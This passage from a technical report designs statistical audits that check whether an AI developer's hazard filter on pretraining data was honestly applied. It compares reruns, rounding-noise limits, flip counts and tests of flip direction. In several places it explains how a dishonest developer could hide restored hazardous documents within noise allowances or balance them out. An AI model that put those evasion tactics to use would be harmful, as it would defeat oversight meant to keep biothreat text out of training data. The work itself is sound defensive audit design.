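The company and the verifier first agree on a random seed, which almost completely determines each token the model should produce. The verifier then runs the claimed model over the company's answer and compares each token with the one the model would have chosen. A token scores zero if it matches. Otherwise, its score is the gap between the two tokens' values in the verifier's run, up to a cap. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

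To find the normal range, the team generated about a million tokens with each of several honest setups, which differed in GPU model, number of GPUs and software. They averaged the scores over batches of tokens and tested the method at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest batches. Within 300 tokens, it separated the 4-bit version from honest runs almost perfectly.

Results depended on which setups the team counted as honest. For one of the three models, pooling two types of GPU widened the normal range so much that the method couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature, which controls how random the answers are. When the verifier used the same setup as the company, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The team also left one honest setup out of the main results for this model because its differences were about as large as those from a deliberate cut in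 precision.

A filter auditor should likewise measure noise only on setups that match the developer's records. If the developer logged H100 GPUs for both runs, adding A100 runs to the noise measurement would only widen the tolerance.

### How many repeat runs

Suppose the auditor compares the main rerun with *k* further honest runs and counts the flips in each comparison. If the developer's run is honest too, it is equally likely to take any place when the runs are ranked by flips, so the chance that it has the most is 1/(k + 1). A rule that fails the developer when its run has the most flips has a false-alarm rate of 5% with 19 further runs and 1% with 99.

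These runs should use different batch sizes, because repeating the same batches on the same GPU would give the same scores. Khatri found that each batch size acts like a new random sample of rounding errors. In 16-bit formats, a model's internal values differed about as much between batch sizes of 4 and 8 as between 4 and 16.

Each run only has to score documents near the threshold. In the example, about 115,000 documents are within 0.1 log-odds of it. Scoring them once would take about eight GPU-hours at the original run's pace, or about 150 GPU-hours for 19 runs.

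The auditor can manage with fewer runs by calculating the spread instead. If flips are independent, the standard deviation of their number is the square root of the expected number:

√5,760 ≈ 76

An honest developer would then exceed 5,760 + 2.33 × 76, or about 5,937 flips, only 1% of the time.

This limit ignores error in the expected number, which the auditor calculates from a measured average shift in log-odds (0.01 in the example). A 10% error in that average would change the expected number by 576, far more than the spread of 76. If the shifts follow a bell curve, measuring them on *n* documents gives the average a typical relative error of about 0.76/√n. With 3,300 documents, that is 1.3%, or another 76 flips. Combining the two sources of error gives a spread of 107 and a limit of about 6,010.

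### Why near-duplicates flip together

Flips aren't fully independent. Some near-duplicates remain after deduplication, and they have almost the same score, so a rounding change that moves one across the threshold may move the others too. The annealing set also includes 28.6 million examples from Flan, a collection that fits existing datasets into question templates, so several examples can contain the same passage.

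If documents flip in groups, the spread becomes

√(g × 5,760)

where *g* is the group size averaged over the flipped documents. Suppose 90% of the flips are single documents and 10% come in groups of 20. Then g = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, which raises the spread from 76 to 129.

No published study seems to measure this grouping for hazard filters. The auditor can avoid guessing by using the MinHash signatures to group near-duplicate flips and counting each group once, in the honest runs as well.

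Even an accurately measured total can fall within the limit when there is a serious problem. In the example, 150 of the unexplained documents have the same text in both runs but score above 0.5 in the rerun. Adding them to the 5,760 flips gives 5,910, which is below even the tighter limit of 5,937. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with rare bugs. Capping token scores at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting rounded weights, but a cap at the 99.999th worked better for rare bugs, because a low cap removes most of the evidence from a few large errors.

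### The test of direction

Rounding noise should produce similar numbers of extra and missing documents, because when two runs differ only in rounding, either could be treated as the original. In one of Khatri's tests, 6,671 decisions changed one way and 6,813 the other.

The flips in the example produce 50 more extra documents than missing ones, well within the expected spread, which is again 76. Including the 150 high-scoring documents raises the surplus to 200, about 2.6 times the spread. A surplus that large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so the test of direction detects a problem that the total count misses. If the flips were grouped as described above, that probability would be about 6%, which is much weaker evidence.

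A surplus of documents needs an explanation other than random rounding, but that explanation can be innocent. For example, if the two runs used different number formats, rounding the classifier's weights might raise or lower most scores slightly. An average rise of 0.0005 in log-odds in the rerun would create a surplus of about 288 documents. The auditor can test this by scoring the same documents in both formats. If the scores don't shift on average, the auditor should look for documents that someone put back after filtering.

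The test can miss small additions. If a developer restored 100 documents from just above the threshold, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect the change about one time in six. The developer could also remove 100 harmless documents from just below the threshold to balance the mismatches in each direction, though the two changes together would add 200 differences to the total.

The test is more sensitive when applied to a single subject, provided the auditor chooses the subject beforehand. If 60 virology papers are extra and 20 are missing, the surplus of 40 is about 4.5 times its expected spread.

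### Excusing only flips near the threshold

The most useful rule for the classifier is to judge each document separately. The auditor accepts a flipped decision only if the rerun's score is so close to the threshold that rounding could have moved it across. To set the maximum distance from the threshold, the auditor measures how far scores move between honest runs and chooses a high percentile of those shifts.

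The table assumes a bell curve with an average shift of 0.01, and about 576,000 documents per unit of log-odds, as in the earlier estimate.

| Percentile of shifts | Limit in log-odds | Honest flips left unexcused | Documents above the threshold within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.025 | 136 | 14,100 |
| 99th | 0.032 | 23 | 18,600 |
| 99.9th | 0.041 | 2 | 23,800 |
| 99.99th | 0.049 | 0.2 | 28,100 |

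The last column counts the documents that a dishonest developer could keep and individually blame on rounding. The 99.9th percentile is a reasonable choice because, if the developer is honest, it would leave about two flips, few enough to investigate by hand.

Measuring such a high percentile takes a fairly large sample. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the largest shift among 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of exceeding the 99.9th percentile. The 99.99th percentile needs 30,000 documents, and scoring those twice would take about four GPU-hours.

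The measured shifts are a better guide than the bell curve, especially if the classifier stores its output in bfloat16. Adjacent bfloat16 values near this threshold are 0.031 apart, so a limit of 0.041 would allow a shift of only one step.

*TAO* (2025), a protocol for settling disputes about neural-network calculations, also sets its limits by percentiles. It takes the largest errors across different inputs and hardware and adds a safety margin. A margin helps keep honest developers from failing because of unusual inputs, but doubling the limit for a hazard filter would roughly double the number of documents a developer could hide.

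The auditor therefore also needs the other tests. A developer who kept all 23,800 documents within the limit could explain each one individually, but the total number of flips and the surplus of extra documents would be far too high.

### Weighting documents by their scores

Another rule adds up how far each extra document scores above the threshold. Honest flips contribute very little, because they are so close to it. If δ is the shift in a document's log-odds and ρ the number of documents per unit, the expected total for extra documents is

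ρ × mean δ² / 4 ≈ 576,000 × 0.000157 / 4 ≈ 23

About 2,880 documents produce that total. A single document with a score of 0.5 adds 4.55, as much as 580 ordinary flips. The 150 high-scoring documents together add at least 682.

Ranking the extra documents by classifier score gives the auditor a sensible order in which to read them. But the score reflects the classifier's confidence, not the danger a document poses. A short note on one crucial laboratory step could score lower than a long, harmless history of virology.

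### The verdict on the 240 documents

The table applies each rule to the three groups of unexplained documents in the example.

| Rule | 150 high-scoring extra documents | 60 extra documents with no source | 30 missing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero differences | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| At most 0.01% of escalated documents | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Number of flips within the measured range | Pass | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
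| Score within measured noise of the threshold | Fail | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Total weight of extra documents | Fail | Depends on their scores | Pass |

All three groups pass under the fixed percentage only if the auditor leaves out the 5,760 flips. Including them raises the total to 6,000 differences, above the limit of 834, so the developer would fail mainly because of rounding.

It makes more sense to combine the rules. The auditor would allow no extra documents at stages that repeat exactly, and no documents without a source. For the classifier, the auditor would excuse only flips near the threshold, and use their number and direction to look for documents hidden among them. The audit can then have three outcomes:

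- **Fail:** at least one extra document has no excuse under these rules, and the developer hasn't explained it with records by an agreed deadline.
- **Inconclusive:** no extra document fails, but the auditor can't explain some missing documents, can't test some documents, or finds too many flips or too large a surplus.
- **Pass:** none of these problems remains.

The 150 high-scoring documents count as a failure because rounding can't explain them. If the auditor shows that the recorded number format turned their scores into "not a number", they no longer count as a failure, because the recorded settings would have produced this corpus. The auditor should still report that the filter let them through.

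The 60 documents without a source also count as a failure, even if they look harmless, because the developer committed to a list of everything that entered the pipeline and these documents aren't on it. The developer could resolve this by producing a forgotten dataset that contains them and was hashed before the audit, provided the documents then pass both hazard filters.

The 30 missing documents are inconclusive evidence until the developer provides the error log for their input file. Their absence can't have added hazardous text to the corpus, so it doesn't justify a failing result.

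The developer fails the audit if any one group fails. Even if the developer explained all 240 documents, the 180,000 lost sources would keep the result inconclusive. The PCAOB is stricter about missing evidence and says auditors should ordinarily count an item they can't test as a deviation. That seems too harsh for documents the developer had to delete, but reasonable for records the developer refuses to provide. A developer also fails under Srivastava and colleagues' scheme if it doesn't hand over a requested value in time.

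### Strict or lenient limits

The argument for strict limits is that any allowed mismatch can hide hazardous text, and a developer who knows the limit can use the full allowance. Wrongly passing a rerun is also harder to correct than wrongly failing one. The PCAOB notes that an auditor who wrongly doubts accounts will ordinarily reach the right conclusion after more checks. An auditor who wrongly accepts them has less reason to keep looking.

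Supporters of lenient limits can argue that honest developers would fail strict limits, especially those with old bfloat16 runs and incomplete logs. More tests also mean more false alarms. With ten independent tests that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, about 10% of honest developers would fail at least one. Developers who expect to fail might refuse audits or keep fewer records.

Those are good reasons to allow for measured noise and to run further checks on a suspicious count or surplus instead of failing it automatically, but not to allow mismatches at stages that repeat exactly. Missing records should never lead to a pass, because a developer shouldn't gain from losing them.

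A few hundred documents among 89 million could matter even if they don't change benchmark scores, so their small number is a weak reason for leniency. Another 150 papers would probably make no measurable difference to biothreat scores, since even fine-tuning on the whole Forget set didn't bring the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues up to the unfiltered model's scores. But a developer who restored papers on purpose would choose the most useful ones, and a general benchmark might not detect that a model had learned one particular protocol. With only 150 documents in question, the auditor can ask a biologist to read them all.
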